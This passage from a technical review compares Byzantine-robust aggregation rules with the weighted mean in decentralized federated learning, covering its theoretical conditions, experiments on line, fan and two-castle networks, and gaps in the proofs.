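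The fan fails the first condition even though its honest workers are connected. A worker at the end of the row is linked to only one other honest worker, so it gives no weight to seven of the nine. The seven missing weights of 1/9 add up to 7/9, and the excess weight on itself and its neighbor adds another 7/9, so $\lambda$ is 14/9. In general, $\lambda$ can be below 1 only if every honest worker has direct links to more than half of the honest workers, counting itself. This is much stricter than requiring a connected network.

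The line fails for the same reason, and more basically because discarding one worker's models can cut the network in two. Suppose the poisoned worker is fifth in the row and each worker holds one digit. If its neighbours discard its models, the four honest workers on one side learn nothing about the digits held by the five on the other. Under the weighted mean, the poisoned worker still passes information between the two sides, because it averages its neighbours' models correctly.

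The second condition is also hard to meet. Wu and colleagues proposed iterative outlier scissor (IOS), a version of FABA that uses weighted averages and always keeps the worker's own model. In the two-castle network, IOS has $\lambda = 2/9$, so $\rho$ must be below 0.19, but Wu and colleagues prove only that $\rho$ is at most 2. Even in a fully connected network, their formula for this bound would satisfy the condition only if less than about 2% of a worker's inputs were poisoned. The true value of $\rho$ may be much smaller than the bound, but for now the guarantee for IOS covers none of the three networks.

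When the conditions fail, the theorem gives no guarantee, which is different from proving that robust rules do badly. When they hold, the final error is of order

$$\left(\frac{\rho^2}{(1-\lambda-4\rho)^2} + \beta^2\right)\xi^2,$$

where $\beta$ measures how unequal the honest workers' long-run influence is. IOS has $\beta = 0$, as does clipped gossip, the rule of He and colleagues, in which each worker clips the differences between its neighbours' models and its own. The trimmed mean, FABA and centred clipping can have a positive $\beta$ in irregular networks, and the guarantee then allows a lasting error even if no worker is poisoned.

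### Experiments on three networks

Peng and colleagues trained softmax regression on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They used static flipping and the same three kinds of data split as in their experiments with a server. In the most uneven split, each worker has its own classes. They compared methods including the trimmed mean, FABA, centred clipping, clipped gossip, IOS, LFighter and RFA, which is based on the geometric median. They report the accuracies as curves.

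| Network | i.i.d. | Dirichlet | Separate classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-castle | All rules close to training without an attack | FABA and IOS best | Weighted mean among the best |
| Line | All rules close to training without an attack | Every rule less accurate | Weighted mean best; trimmed mean, FABA, IOS, RFA and LFighter drop sharply |
| Fan | Robust rules such as IOS ahead of the weighted mean | Robust rules start to lose accuracy | Weighted mean best; trimmed mean, FABA and IOS drop sharply |

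The differences between networks fit the theory. With separate classes, the weighted mean has a clear advantage in the line and fan networks, where robust rules exclude much of the honest data. In the two-castle network, where the predicted difference is small, the weighted mean is only one of several good rules.

Robust rules also outperformed the weighted mean in a larger test, which trained a ResNet-34 on Tiny-ImageNet in the two-castle network. The mean was less accurate than the robust rules with i.i.d. and Dirichlet data, and came second to RFA with separate classes. With separate classes, it stayed in the top three when Peng and colleagues poisoned two or three of the ten workers, or enlarged the network to 20 or 30 workers with one poisoned. RFA's result gives reason to doubt that the mean is generally the best choice for heterogeneous data, especially since the geometric median also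 withstood label flipping in Allouah and colleagues' experiments.

As in the experiments with a server, giving workers separate classes leaves no correct labels to counteract the wrong ones. Peng and colleagues' published code includes dynamic flipping, but the paper's experiments use only static flipping.

The position of the poisoned worker also affects the comparison. The fan puts it at the hub, which is bad for robust rules because only the links along the row then connect the honest workers. If it were at one end of the row, the local rate would fall from 1/3 to 1/4, and an honest hub would connect the other honest workers. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) likewise finds that, with Byzantine workers, the same network can meet or fail its condition for robustness depending on where the attackers are. According to *Optimizing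 Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026), most studies treat the attackers' position as a secondary detail. If the mixing matrix is doubly stochastic, an attacker can't raise the weighted mean's final error bound by choosing a central worker to poison.

### Gaps in the proofs

The theory covers only workers that compute full gradients. Peng and colleagues used full gradients for MNIST but batches of 32 images for the neural networks, so the neural network results suggest, but do not prove, that the conclusions extend to noisy gradients.

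The lower bound for robust rules covers only rules that return the common value of a worker's honest inputs whenever those inputs are identical and outnumber the poisoned ones. The trimmed mean and FABA do this, and so does IOS if the poisoned inputs have less than half the weight. Centred clipping and clipped gossip do not, because clipping reduces a poisoned model's influence without removing it. The bound therefore doesn't rule out a better result from a clipping rule.

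The networks in that proof also differ from those in the experiments. In the main example, four honest workers are all linked to one another, and each is also linked to two of four poisoned workers. The local rate is 1/3 but the global rate is 1/2, so according to the theory, the robust rule should do better there. In every network the proof constructs, the global rate is at least as high as the local one, so the proof never shows a robust rule doing worse in a network where the weighted mean should do better. The example of the median on the fan does show this, but only for one rule and one arrangement of data.

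The most important assumption in practice is that poisoned workers average honestly. Wu and colleagues dropped this assumption in a test on a two-castle network with ten honest and two Byzantine workers, where each honest worker had images of only one MNIST digit. The table gives the honest workers' average accuracy.

| Attack | Weighted mean | IOS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Random noise around the honest average | 15.8% | 91.7% |
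| Reversed honest average | 49.0% | 91.7% |
| Messages that cancel the neighbours' influence | 10.0% | 91.6% |
| Copy of an honest neighbour's model | 91.7% | 88.8% |
| ALIE | 91.1% | 82.8% |

The weighted mean did better against the last two attacks, whose messages stay close to honest ones, but it failed against the other three. A poisoned worker in the line could do similar damage without sending extreme values. If it stopped averaging and sent only a model trained on its own wrong labels, it would cut the two honest groups off from each other and keep pulling both towards that model.
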